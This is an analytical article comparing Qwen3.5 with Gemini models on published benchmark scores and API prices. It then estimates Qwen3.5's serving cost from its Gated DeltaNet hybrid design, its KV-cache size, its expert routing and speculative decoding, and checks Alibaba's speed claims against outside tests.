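Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on 23 of the 40 language tests and Qwen3.5 on 17. The split by subject is more informative than the total. Qwen3.5 won 12 of the 15 tests in which a model works as an agent, searching the web, calling software tools or fixing code, but only 5 of the other 25. A selection shows the pattern:

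| Test | What it measures | Qwen3.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | following precise instructions | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts on the web | 69.0 | 59.2 |
| DeepPlanning | planning over many steps | 34.3 | 23.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| LongBench v2 | answering questions about long texts | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | solving programming problems | 83.6 | 90.7 |
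| PolyMATH | mathematics in many languages | 73.3 | 81.6 |
| HLE | very hard academic questions | 28.7 | 37.5 |

The team ran HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) both with and without tools. Qwen3.5 was almost nine points behind Gemini 3 Pro without tools, but scored 48.3 to Gemini's 45.8 with them. Qwen3.5 may store fewer facts but be good at looking them up. If so, a customer can make up part of the difference by turning on web search, but the search results add input tokens, which increase the bill.

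Qwen3.5 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro on 23 image and video tests and lower on 15, with one tie. It compared best on tests of locating objects and judging spatial relations, such as EmbSpatialBench, where it scored 84.5 against 61.2. It did worse than Gemini 3 Pro on most of the video tests.

Alibaba chose which tests to publish and had an interest in the results. Some of its choices helped its model. On BabyVision, Qwen3.5 beat Gemini's 49.7 by running code, which raised its score from 43.3 to 52.3. On BrowseComp, the team tried two ways of clearing old search results from the model's context and reported both scores, 69.0 and 78.6. But the team was stricter with its own model on MathVision, where it used one fixed prompt for Qwen3.5 and gave the other models the better of two results. At least one of the Gemini scores, the 54.2 on Terminal Bench 2, also matches Google's own figure.

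Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that runs its own tests of AI models, gave Qwen3.5-397B-A17B 45 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks. That is slightly below the 48 points Gemini 3 Pro had scored earlier in the year. The day after Qwen3.5's release, Artificial Analysis ranked it third among models with downloadable weights, behind two considerably larger models, GLM-5 with 50 points and Kimi K2.5 with 47.

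The firm also found that Qwen3.5 is weak on factual knowledge, as its HLE scores suggest. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that deducts points for wrong answers, Qwen3.5 scored −30, meaning it gave more wrong answers than right ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored −10 at a medium setting. Artificial Analysis attributes such results partly to size, because models with more parameters can store more facts. Being relatively small probably also helps make Qwen3.5 cheap to run, so its size may partly explain both the low price and the gaps in its knowledge.

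It is therefore fair to call the two models "comparable" overall, but "matching" is too strong for tasks that depend on knowledge from training. For work with software tools, Qwen3.5 may have been the better choice regardless of price.

The comparison was also soon out of date. By April, Artificial Analysis had scored Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 57. That was twelve points above Qwen3.5, four times Gemini 3 Pro's lead. Google charged the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as for Gemini 3 Pro, so the price ratio did not change.

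### Gemini 3 Flash

Google also sold a cheaper model at the time, Gemini 3 Flash, for $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Google advertised it in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* as "less than a quarter the cost of 3 Pro". Its list price is exactly a quarter of 3 Pro's for prompts up to 200K tokens and less than a quarter for longer ones, because Flash has no surcharge for long prompts.

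Here is the price of Qwen3.5-Plus as a percentage of Gemini 3 Flash's. The figures are the same for input and output.

| Input tokens per request | Beijing | Singapore at launch | Singapore by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 128K | 23% | 80% | 80% |
| 128K to 256K | 58% | 80% | 80% |
| 256K to 1M | 116% | 240% | 100% |

For a customer outside China, most of the price advantage disappears. Short requests to Qwen3.5-Plus in Singapore were 20% cheaper than on Flash, but long ones initially cost well over twice as much. Alibaba later cut its Singapore rates for long inputs to $0.50 and $3, the same as Google's price for Flash. That may be a coincidence, though it would be an odd one. If Alibaba was matching Google's price, that would explain the cut without any change in serving cost. For work that can wait, Google's batch discount made Flash cheaper even on short inputs, at $0.25 per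 million input tokens compared with $0.40 for Qwen3.5-Plus in Singapore.

Flash is a closer match for Qwen3.5-Plus than Gemini 3 Pro is by position in the product range. Alibaba Cloud describes its Plus class as a balance of performance, speed and cost, and calls only its Max class "most powerful". The Qwen team called Qwen3.5-Plus a flagship in the launch post, but Caixin reported the same day that Alibaba was planning a more powerful Qwen3.5-Max.

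A model's position matters less to a buyer than its results, and Alibaba had good reason to choose Gemini 3 Pro for comparison because its own model came close to Pro in most tests. Gemini 3 Flash might have come close too. Google claimed that Flash beat the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on many benchmarks, but Alibaba left Flash out of its tables. A developer choosing a model in February 2026 would have needed to try Flash and Alibaba's model on their own tasks, and Flash's price would have been a more useful starting point than Pro's.

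### The current models

Both companies have replaced their top models since then. Alibaba Cloud charges 10 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max in Beijing and in the "Global" mode. In Singapore, it charges 10.938 and 32.813 yuan ($1.50 and $4.50). Google Cloud charges $4 for input and $20 for output for both Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, the most expensive models in its current series. The next table shows Alibaba's prices as percentages of Google's in early December 2026, again with input first. The Beijing prices are converted at 7 yuan to the dollar.

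| Alibaba's model | Google's model | Beijing and "Global" | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | 36% / 21% | 37.5% / 22.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, up to 256K | Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | 7% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus, up to 256K | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 19% / 15% | 27% / 21% |

A request with 10,000 input tokens and 4,500 output tokens costs about a quarter as much on Alibaba's top model as on Google's. In November, when Google was giving customers credits worth half of what they spent on Carbon and Argon, Alibaba's price for the same request was just over half of Google's.

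In February, Alibaba charged customers in Singapore 60% of Gemini 3 Pro's input price for short requests to Qwen3-Max, and customers in Beijing 18%. It has since raised the price of its best model in China and now charges only slightly more for it abroad.

Comparing Alibaba's middle tier with Google's top tier still gives a price ratio near one eighteenth. In Beijing, before Alibaba's temporary discount, output from Qwen3.7-Plus costs 5.7% as much as output from Gemini 4 Carbon. It costs 15% as much as output from Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest Gemini 4 model.

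There may soon be a similar price gap between the cheapest models. Qwen3.8-Flash's Beijing price is 15% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's for input and 10% for output. Google is charging an introductory price of $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output until 31 December 2026, and will then double both rates. If Alibaba doesn't change its prices, Qwen3.8-Flash will then cost about one thirteenth as much for input and one nineteenth as much for output.

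## What the model's design implies for serving cost

Alibaba does not publish what it spends to run Qwen3.5-Plus, and prices are weak evidence of it. But the design of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B is public, so anyone can calculate how much memory it needs and how much data the chips have to move for each token. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, notes that Alibaba has not published a technical report on the model, so the details come from the model card, a configuration file and the launch post.

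### Why memory limits decoding

A GPU stores the model's weights in memory and must move them to its arithmetic units each time it uses them. In prefill, it moves each weight once and applies it to many prompt tokens, so the speed of the arithmetic is the limit. In decoding, it normally has to move the weights again for each new token of a reply. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a paper on serving models of this kind, describes prefill as limited by computation and decoding as limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read from memory.

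If an operator stores each parameter in one byte and serves a single user, the chips have to read 17 GB for each output token, because each token uses 17 billion parameters. They also perform about 34 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition per parameter. A chip that can read 8 terabytes per second and perform 4,000 trillion operations per second, roughly like Nvidia's B200, would take about 2 milliseconds to read the parameters and less than a hundredth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic. Splitting the model over several chips shortens both times, but reading still takes much longer than the arithmetic.

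Operators reduce the waste by decoding many customers' requests together as a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. The chips still have to read the stored data on earlier tokens separately for each request. For each output token, they move

weights read per pass ÷ requests in the batch + the request's own stored data.

Qwen3.5's design makes the second term much smaller than in Qwen3-235B-A22B. Its effect on the first depends on the size of the batch.

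### Gated DeltaNet and ordinary attention

Each token passes through 60 layers. A layer first combines the token with information from earlier tokens, then sends it through the mixture of experts. The layers are arranged in 15 groups of four. In each group, the first three layers use a method called Gated DeltaNet to bring in earlier information, and the fourth uses ordinary attention. The model therefore has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers and 15 attention layers.

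In an ordinary attention layer, the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. The serving software stores the old keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them, but the chips must reread the whole cache for each new token. Both the size of the cache and the time needed to read it grow with the length of the text.

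Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, developed a layer that stores a matrix of fixed size, the state, instead of a growing list. Each new token updates the state by the rule

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ,

and the output is Sₜqₜ. The symbols have these meanings:

- Sₜ is the state after token t. In Qwen3.5 it is a matrix of 128 × 128 numbers, and each layer has 64 of them, one for each of its parallel "heads".
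- kₜ, vₜ and qₜ are the token's key, value and query, with 128 numbers each.
- αₜ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old state the layer keeps.
- βₜ, also between 0 and 1, controls how strongly it writes the new value.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so vₜkₜᵀ is a 128 × 128 matrix.

Multiplying the state by a key retrieves the value stored under that key. If the key has length 1, the rule gives

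Sₜkₜ = αₜ(1 − βₜ) Sₜ₋₁kₜ + βₜvₜ.

The layer now stores a blend of the old value and the new one under this key. If βₜ is 1, the new value replaces the old one. Values under keys at right angles to kₜ are only multiplied by αₜ. The model computes αₜ and βₜ from each token, so it can learn to overwrite one item or, by setting αₜ near 0, to clear nearly everything when the subject changes.

The fixed size limits what the layer can recall. A state with 128 columns can hold at most 128 keys at right angles to one another, and beyond that the stored values interfere. Yang and colleagues tested whether a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters could find a number hidden in a text. It succeeded every time with texts of about 1,000 tokens, but only 29.6% of the time with texts of 8,000. Ordinary attention stores every token's exact key and value, which is why designers of models like Qwen3.5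 still use it in some layers.

### Memory per request

Only the 15 ordinary attention layers need a KV cache. Each has two key-value heads, with 256 numbers in each key and each value, and a number normally takes two bytes:

15 layers × 2 heads × 256 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 30,720 bytes per token.

This is about 31 KB per token, or 8.1 GB for a request of 262,144 tokens, the most the downloadable model natively supports.

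All 94 layers of Qwen3-235B-A22B use ordinary attention, with four key-value heads each, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The report doesn't give the head size, but a Hugging Face configuration file for a smaller Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model has 128 numbers per head. If Qwen3-235B-A22B uses the same size, its cache takes 192,512 bytes per token. The original version handled 128K tokens, but LM Studio's *Qwen3 235B A22B 2507* lists 262,144 for an updated one. At that length the cache takes 50.5 GB, 6.3 times as much as Qwen3.5's. An attention layer needs 2,048 bytes per token in either model, so the whole saving comes from Qwen3.5 having 15 such layers instead of 94.

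Qwen3.5 also has to store the DeltaNet states:

45 layers × 64 heads × 128 × 128 numbers × 4 bytes = 189 MB.

The calculation uses four bytes per number, the default in Modular's serving software. A buffer of recent inputs adds about 3 MB. For two smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, the same calculation gives 49.1 and 146.8 MiB, matching the sizes Wang and Wang report (a MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte).

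| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with a KV cache | 15 of 60 | 94 of 94 |
| KV cache per token | 31 KB | 193 KB |
| KV cache at 32,768 tokens | 1.0 GB | 6.3 GB |
| KV cache at 262,144 tokens | 8.1 GB | 50.5 GB |
| Fixed state per request | 0.19 GB | none |

The state of the 45 Gated DeltaNet layers takes 189 MB per request, regardless of the request's length. If those layers used ordinary attention like the other 15, their cache would reach that size at 2,048 tokens. Gated DeltaNet therefore uses more memory than ordinary attention would for shorter requests, but it saves 24 GB at 262,144 tokens.

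### Memory for the weights and the 60% figure

The 60% memory saving in the Chinese launch reports probably comes from the difference in size between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Max. If Qwen3-Max has close to a trillion parameters, as *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* has it, Qwen3.5's weights need

1 − 397 ÷ 1,000 = 60.3%

less memory at the same number of bytes per parameter.

That explanation is an inference, because Alibaba has not said how it arrived at the figure. If Qwen3-Max had 1.1 trillion parameters, the saving would be 64%. The comparison also assumes Alibaba stores both models at the same precision. If it stored Qwen3-Max at one byte per parameter and Qwen3.5 at two, the saving would be about 21%.

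Qwen3-235B-A22B doesn't fit the claim nearly as well. Qwen3.5 has 69% more parameters, so its weights need more memory, and its smaller KV cache has to offset that. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3.5 needs less memory in total only when the operator handles at least eight requests of 262,144 tokens at once. The memory saving would reach 60% at about 50 such requests.

A saving of 60% in weight memory would reduce an operator's costs by about 60% only in special cases. An operator with few customers still has to pay for enough hardware to hold one copy of the model, so needing less hardware matters a great deal, but operators often rent or buy whole servers. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Qwen3.5 fit on one server with eight B200 chips, which have 180 GB of memory each, while a trillion-parameter model needs 2,000 GB and therefore two servers, which is twice the hardware. At one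 byte per parameter, both models fit on one server, and the smaller model only leaves more memory for requests.

Compression can reduce the memory requirement further. The Qwen3.5-397B-A17B guide from vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, describes a version with about four bits per parameter that takes 239 GB and runs on a single AMD chip with 288 GB of memory. A trillion-parameter model compressed to the same degree would take about 600 GB, slightly too much for two of these chips.

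### Why 17 billion active parameters understate the traffic

Each layer of Qwen3.5 has one shared expert that every token uses and 512 others, from which a router picks ten for each token. The parameter counts imply that every token uses a common set of about 9.4 billion parameters and that each of the 512 experts has 0.757 billion, summed over all layers. One token therefore uses 9.4 + 10 × 0.757 ≈ 17 billion parameters.

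But different tokens use different experts, and the chips have to read every expert that at least one token in the batch needs. If the router chose evenly and independently, a batch of *B* tokens would use on average

512 × (1 − (1 − 10/512)^*B*)

experts per layer. The same method works for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 128 experts per layer, uses eight per token and has no shared expert. The table shows the results when each request contributes one token.

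| Requests in the batch | Experts used per layer in Qwen3.5 | Parameters read, Qwen3.5 | Parameters read, Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17 billion | 22 billion |
| 8 | 75 | 66 billion | 99 billion |
| 32 | 240 | 191 billion | 206 billion |
| 64 | 367 | 287 billion | 231 billion |
| 256 | 509 | 395 billion | 235 billion |

With a batch of 64 requests, the chips read 72% of Qwen3.5's parameters in every pass. With about 40 or more requests in a batch, they read more weights for Qwen3.5 than for Qwen3-235B-A22B, although Qwen3.5 has fewer active parameters. Requests use some experts more than others, so a real batch probably needs somewhat fewer experts than the table shows.

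The active parameter count is a better guide to arithmetic. Each token needs about 34 billion operations with the weights, regardless of batch size. Arithmetic is the limit during prefill of short prompts, so having 17 billion active parameters instead of 22 billion suggests a saving of about 23% there.

Large batches are still worthwhile, because processing 256 requests together instead of one cuts the weights read per output token from 17 billion parameters to 1.5 billion. A company running the model for its own staff often can't fill such batches, so it may pay far more per token than a host with many customers, which can.

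In large batches, each request's own data accounts for more of the memory traffic than the model's weights do, and here Qwen3.5 has a clear advantage. Suppose an operator has one server with eight B200 chips and 1,440 GB of memory, stores the weights at one byte per parameter, and fills the remaining memory with requests. For each output token, the chips read the request's KV cache once and both read and write its DeltaNet state.

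| | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests of 32,768 tokens that fit | 872 | 191 |
| Data moved per output token | 1.8 GB | 7.5 GB |
| Requests of 262,144 tokens that fit | 126 | 23 |
| Data moved per output token | 11.3 GB | 58.4 GB |

Qwen3.5 moves about four times less data per token at the shorter length and five times less at the longer one. These ratios are in the same range as the decoding throughput gains the Qwen team reported over this model, 3.5 and 7.2 times. The estimate is rough because real servers need some memory for other purposes and do not use all their bandwidth, but it shows that the design could produce gains of this size without special hardware.

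The launch material gives only the total size of Qwen3-Max, so the same calculation isn't possible for it. Its weights would take at least 1,000 GB of the 1,440 GB, leaving less than half as much room for requests as Qwen3.5 does. This may be one reason the team reported larger gains over Qwen3-Max.

### Predicting several tokens at once

The Qwen team also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead. The serving software can use a small extra module to draft the next few tokens. The full model then checks the drafted tokens in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The downloadable files are 13 GB larger than 397 billion two-byte parameters would be. One additional layer of 512 experts would take almost exactly that much space, so the difference is probably this module.

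Each drafted token that the model accepts gives the operator one more token from the same pass. According to vLLM's guide, Nvidia measured an average of 3.2 to 3.3 tokens per pass on recorded sessions of coding agents, using three drafted tokens per pass, which allows a maximum of four.

Those numbers overstate the saving because the drafted tokens also use experts. For a single user, a pass over four tokens with independently selected experts would use 39 billion parameters, instead of 17 billion for one token. At 3.2 tokens per pass, that is about 12 billion per token, a reduction of 29%. Neighbouring tokens may share experts, which would increase the saving.

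Drafts also take up memory. When the model rejects one, the software has to return to the DeltaNet state from before it, which can't be recovered from the newer state. PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026) describes a serving program, TokenSpeed, that stores a separate state for each draft. With three drafts, a request would need four states, or 755 MB, as much as the KV cache of almost 25,000 tokens. On a full server, the operator has to run fewer requests at once to make room. According to the vLLM guide, drafting lowers throughput when many requests are running, and in PyTorch's tests the gain disappeared at 64 simultaneous requests with short outputs. Drafting therefore does more to shorten a single user's wait than to lower the cost per token on a busy server.

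### Long inputs

The 15 ordinary attention layers still become more expensive as the input gets longer. In prefill, each token's query has to meet the keys and values of all the tokens before it, which on average is half the prompt. For a prompt of *n* tokens, the attention arithmetic per token is about

15 layers × 32 query heads × 256 numbers × 4 operations × *n*/2 = 245,760*n*,

compared with about 34 billion operations for the rest of the model. The two are equal at about 138,000 tokens. Per token, reading a prompt of 262,144 tokens takes 2.9 times as much arithmetic as reading a very short one, and reading a million tokens takes 8.2 times as much. Alibaba's higher rates for long inputs therefore have some basis in cost.

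Qwen3-235B-A22B reaches the point of equality much sooner, at about 29,000 tokens. It needs 4.5 times as much arithmetic as Qwen3.5 for a 262,144-token prompt.

Decoding also becomes more expensive as the context grows. At one million tokens, a single request's KV cache takes 31 GB, and the chips have to read all of it for each pass. PyTorch found that decoding for one user was only about 16% slower at a million tokens than at 128,000. An operator with a large batch should expect a bigger slowdown, because reading the weights doesn't take longer as the context grows, and it makes up a much smaller share of the work per token in a large batch than for one user.

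### Reusing earlier work

Caching is useful for conversations because the customer's software usually resends the whole history with each new question. With ordinary attention, the serving software can reuse a stored KV cache up to any token.

The serving software can't recover an earlier DeltaNet state from a later one, because each state blends all the tokens processed so far. Suppose a new request shares only the first 5,000 tokens of a 7,000-token text. The software can reuse the stored keys and values for those 5,000 tokens, but not the state after token 7,000. Unless it also saved a state at or before token 5,000, the chips have to process the shared text again from the beginning.

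*Marconi* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presented the first system for efficient reuse in models that mix the two types of layer. Saving a state after every token would solve the problem, but *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) rules this out for Qwen3.5 because it would take far too much memory. The saved states for the 300,000-token novel would take 57 TB, compared with 9 GB for the KV cache. Even saving one state every 1,024 tokens would take six times as much memory as the cache.

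Software can avoid most of this expense in ordinary conversations, because it can predict where the shared text will end. In Wang and Wang's study of chats, coding agents, questions about documents and a search through possible solutions to mathematics problems, between 79% and 100% of the reusable tokens were in stretches that ended at the boundary of an earlier turn, where the software can save a state in advance. In PyTorch's test with simulated agents, more than 90% of the input was already in TokenSpeed's cache.

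*HiState* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem with agents that edit their own history. These agents shorten old messages or return to an earlier step and change it, so the shared text may end in the middle of a message. The paper's system moves old states to solid-state drives, which are slower than memory but much cheaper. This works because a request needs only one state, however many the operator has saved. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the paper estimates that loading a state takes 10.9 milliseconds from a drive and 0.8 from the server's main memory. On recorded agent sessions, the system shortened the longest waits for a first token by a factor of up to 5.7 compared with vLLM using Marconi's method.

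The vLLM guide still describes reusing these states as experimental, so some operators may repeat work they could avoid with an ordinary model. Alibaba doesn't disclose what software it uses for Qwen3.5-Plus. Its explicit cache would suit a model of this design, because customers mark the text they want to store, which shows the operator where to save a state.

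## Speed tests and the eightfold claim

The memory calculation suggests that Qwen3.5 should decode long texts several times as fast as Qwen3-235B-A22B. The Qwen team published a speed comparison at launch, and several outside groups have since timed the model on various chips.

### The Qwen team's test

The team gave only ratios of decoding throughput in its launch post on Alibaba Cloud. The Decoder reproduced the team's bar chart, which also compares the two older models with each other.

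| Comparison | At 32K tokens of context | At 256K tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B against Qwen3-Max | 8.6 times | 19.0 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B against Qwen3-235B-A22B | 3.5 times | 7.2 times |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B against Qwen3-Max | 2.5 times | 2.6 times |

The team named the models and the two context lengths. It did not give the tokens per second, the type or number of chips, the serving software, the precision (how many bits store each parameter), the batch size or the speed at which each user received tokens. It did not say whether Qwen3.5 was drafting several tokens at a time. Nobody outside Alibaba can repeat the comparison with Qwen3-Max, because they don't have its weights.

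Qwen3.5's advantage grows with the context because its KV cache grows only about a sixth as fast as that of Qwen3-235B-A22B. At 32K tokens, reading the weights can still be a large part of the work, but at 256K the cache matters much more. The two older models slow down almost equally as the context grows, which is consistent with Qwen3-Max also using ordinary attention in every layer, though its design is unpublished.

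The ratios also hint at the missing conditions. In the earlier estimate for a full server, Qwen3.5's advantage over Qwen3-235B-A22B grew only from about four times at 32K to five times at 256K. With only eight requests in the batch for both models, the same method gives 1.9 and 3.8 times, a doubling like the one the team reported. If drafting then nearly doubled Qwen3.5's speed and the older model had no such feature, the ratios would be close to 3.5 and 7.2. Other combinations of settings would fit too, so this is only a guess about what the team did.

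Qwen3.5's advantage over Qwen3-235B-A22B may disappear for shorter texts. With 64 requests of 8,192 tokens each, at one byte per parameter, the chips would move 5.1 GB per output token for Qwen3.5 and 5.2 GB for the older model. The team published no ratios for texts of this length, although many chats are even shorter.

"Eight times" therefore fairly describes only one of the team's four ratios for Qwen3.5, the one against Qwen3-Max at 32K tokens. The gain over Qwen3-Max was probably smaller for short chats.

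### From speed to cost

An operator who pays for chips by the hour can convert throughput into a cost:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware price ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000.

A chip that costs $2 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens per second produces 3.6 million tokens an hour, so each million costs $0.56. With 8.6 times the throughput, the cost per million falls by 88%, to $0.065. The percentage saved is the same at any hourly price, provided both models run on the same hardware.

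The team's other throughput gains of 3.5, 7.2 and 19.0 times would imply savings of 71%, 86% and 95%. A 60% saving requires only 2.5 times the throughput, less than any gain the team reported for Qwen3.5. So the eightfold gain and the 60% saving can't both apply to decoding the same text on the same hardware.

Both claims could be true if the 60% was a price cut. Alibaba's output price for short requests in Singapore was exactly 60% below Qwen3-Max's, and the company may have kept the rest of the saving as margin. For example, if it used to spend 50 cents on tokens it sold for a dollar, then after an 88% cut in cost and a 60% cut in price, it would spend 6 cents on tokens it sold for 40 cents. Its gross margin would rise from 50% to about 85%.

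Prefill could explain the difference even if the 60% figure was a reduction in cost. If decoding made up 68% of the cost of serving Qwen3-Max and prefill cost the same for both models, an 88% saving on decoding would reduce the total by 60%. Prefill probably became cheaper too, since Qwen3.5 is much smaller, in which case decoding must have made up less than 68% of the old cost.

Idle capacity is a less convincing explanation. An operator pays for chips whether or not customers are using them, so a faster model saves little if the chips it frees stand idle. But for this to reduce the saving from 88% to 60%, Alibaba's use of its chips would have had to fall from, say, 80% of the time to 23%, and a large cloud company can usually find other work for idle chips.

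Alibaba may also have used a different baseline or text length for each figure. On short requests, the gain over Qwen3-Max might well be about 2.5 times.

### Total throughput and speed per user

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that measures how fast different chips and serving programs run the same model. In its standard long-prompt test, each request has about 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. SemiAnalysis counts both in its throughput figures, so only about one in nine of the counted tokens is output. These totals are much higher than decoding throughput, and they can't confirm or refute the Qwen team's ratios.

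An operator has to choose between high total throughput and high speed for each user. Larger batches lower the cost per token, but each pass takes longer, so each user waits longer for the next token. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* gives detailed results for AMD's MI355X chip at eight-bit precision in May 2026. Its cost figures assume $1.48 per chip per hour.

| Chips used | Simultaneous requests | Total tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
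|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1,268 | 75 | $0.32 |
| 2 | 16 | 3,176 | 47 | $0.13 |
| 2 | 32 | 4,347 | 32 | $0.09 |
| 4 | 128 | 5,020 | 18 | $0.08 |
| 4 | 256 | 6,409 | 12 | $0.06 |

From the top row to the bottom row, each chip does five times as much work, and each user waits 6.5 times as long for a token.

SemiAnalysis had tested more chips by August. Its *Running Qwen3.5 on B200* and the matching pages for the B300, MI355X, GB300 NVL72 and MI325X give the results. The next table shows total tokens per second per chip at four speeds per user, again with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. A dash means there is no result.

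| Chip | Precision | 50 per user | 100 per user | 150 per user | 200 per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 4-bit | 15,815 | 10,337 | 7,165 | 5,286 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4-bit | 12,503 | 7,924 | 5,679 | 4,360 |
| AMD MI355X | 4-bit | 6,209 | 4,208 | 2,830 | – |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 8-bit | – | 4,920 | 1,878 | 1,034 |
| AMD MI325X | 8-bit | 707 | – | – | – |

On the B200, raising each user's speed from 50 to 200 tokens per second cuts total throughput by 65%. The cost per million tokens rises from $0.038 to $0.11 at the lowest rental rate SemiAnalysis uses, $1.73 an hour. On the older MI325X, going from 30 to 50 tokens per second halves throughput. At 50 tokens per second per user, the B300 has 26% higher throughput than the B200, but it costs more to rent, so its cost per million tokens is slightly higher, at $0.040.

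SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Qwen3.5* ranks chips only at the same speed per user, so that no chip can rank first by making its users wait unreasonably long. The Qwen team may not have held speed equal in its comparison. If it filled each server with as many requests as would fit, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Max could have been serving their users at quite different speeds.

### How much the settings matter

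Software alone can change throughput as much as a new model can. SemiAnalysis first tested Qwen3.5 on AMD's MI355X chip on 20 February 2026, four days after the model's release. At 40 tokens per second per user, each chip handled 192 tokens per second in total. By 19 May, the same type of chip handled 3,660 at the same precision, or 19 times as many. AMD engineers had improved the code that the serving program SGLang runs on AMD chips, and SemiAnalysis now ran each copy of the model on two or four chips instead of eight.

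That comparison makes the gain look larger because the February set-up could barely reach 40 tokens per second per user. At 20 tokens per second, the gain was 3.9 times. That is still larger than the 3.5 times that the Qwen team reported over Qwen3-235B-A22B at a 32K context length. The team's ratios therefore depend partly on how carefully it tuned the software for each model.

Drafting also has a large effect. In SemiAnalysis' *B200 FP8*, a B200 at eight-bit precision handled 2,984 tokens per second with drafting and 890 without it, with 1,024 tokens in and 1,024 out and each user receiving 73 tokens per second. The PyTorch test that found no gain from drafting at 64 simultaneous requests compared equal numbers of requests, while SemiAnalysis compared equal speeds per user. Because drafting made each reply faster, the operator could serve about 90 simultaneous requests at that speed with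 drafting and 25 without.

A better drafting module can increase the speed further. LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) describes DFlash, which proposes a whole block of tokens at once rather than one at a time. On eight B200 chips at 16-bit precision, a single coding request ran more than 4.3 times as fast with DFlash as without drafting, and 1.5 times as fast as with Qwen3.5's own module. This implies that Qwen3.5's module made the request almost three times as fast as it was without drafting.

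The type of work also changes the figures. According to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Chip comparison*, Nvidia's H200 handled 19,260 tokens per second at 86 per user on recorded sessions of coding agents. The figure is high for a chip older and slower than the B200 because nearly all the input in such sessions repeats earlier text, and cached tokens count towards the total although the chips do little work on them. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives a median input of 140,000 tokens for the full set of recordings, and software could in theory take about 99% of the input from a cache. For Qwen3.5, SemiAnalysis used a version of the set cut to fit the model's context window, according to *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*.

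The H100 reached 6,053 tokens per second on the same task, less than a third of the H200's figure. Memory may be the reason. With one byte per parameter, the weights leave 243 GB free on a server with eight H100s and 731 GB on one with eight H200s, three times as much room for requests and cached text.

### Tests by software makers and a cloud company

The makers of serving programs publish their own tests, usually with settings that show their software at its best. vLLM (2026) aimed for the highest total throughput, while the PyTorch post on TokenSpeed reported the highest speed for one user. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out chips, ran the model with fairly ordinary settings.

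| Test | Chips and precision | Input and output tokens | Simultaneous requests | Throughput per chip | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 16 to 24 GB200, 4-bit | 8,192 / 1,024 | up to 5,120 | 25,000 in total | not published |
| Lambda | 8 B200, 16-bit | 8,192 / 1,024 | 32 | 1,428 in total | 43 |
| TokenSpeed | 8 B200, 4-bit | agent sessions starting at 50,000 tokens | 1 | 73 output | 580 |

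If vLLM reached its peak with 5,120 requests, each user received only about 9 to 13 tokens per second on average, including the wait for the reply to begin. TokenSpeed is at the other extreme, with eight chips serving one user. At $1.73 per chip per hour, those chips would cost $6.63 per million output tokens. The same calculation gives about $0.35 for a B200 that serves each user at 50 tokens per second, even if output has to cover the full hardware cost.

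Lambda and SemiAnalysis used the same type of chip and requests of the same length, and their users received tokens at similar speeds. But SemiAnalysis measured almost nine times as much throughput per chip. SemiAnalysis used four-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, and probably also newer software and drafting.

The vLLM team used separate chips for the two phases of its test, with eight for decoding and between eight and 16 for prefill. With 12 or fewer prefill chips, the decoding chips had to wait for work, so a balanced system needs around 14 to 16. At that balance, an output token takes four to five times as much chip time as an input token. Alibaba charges six times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, which is not far from the ratio of chip time.

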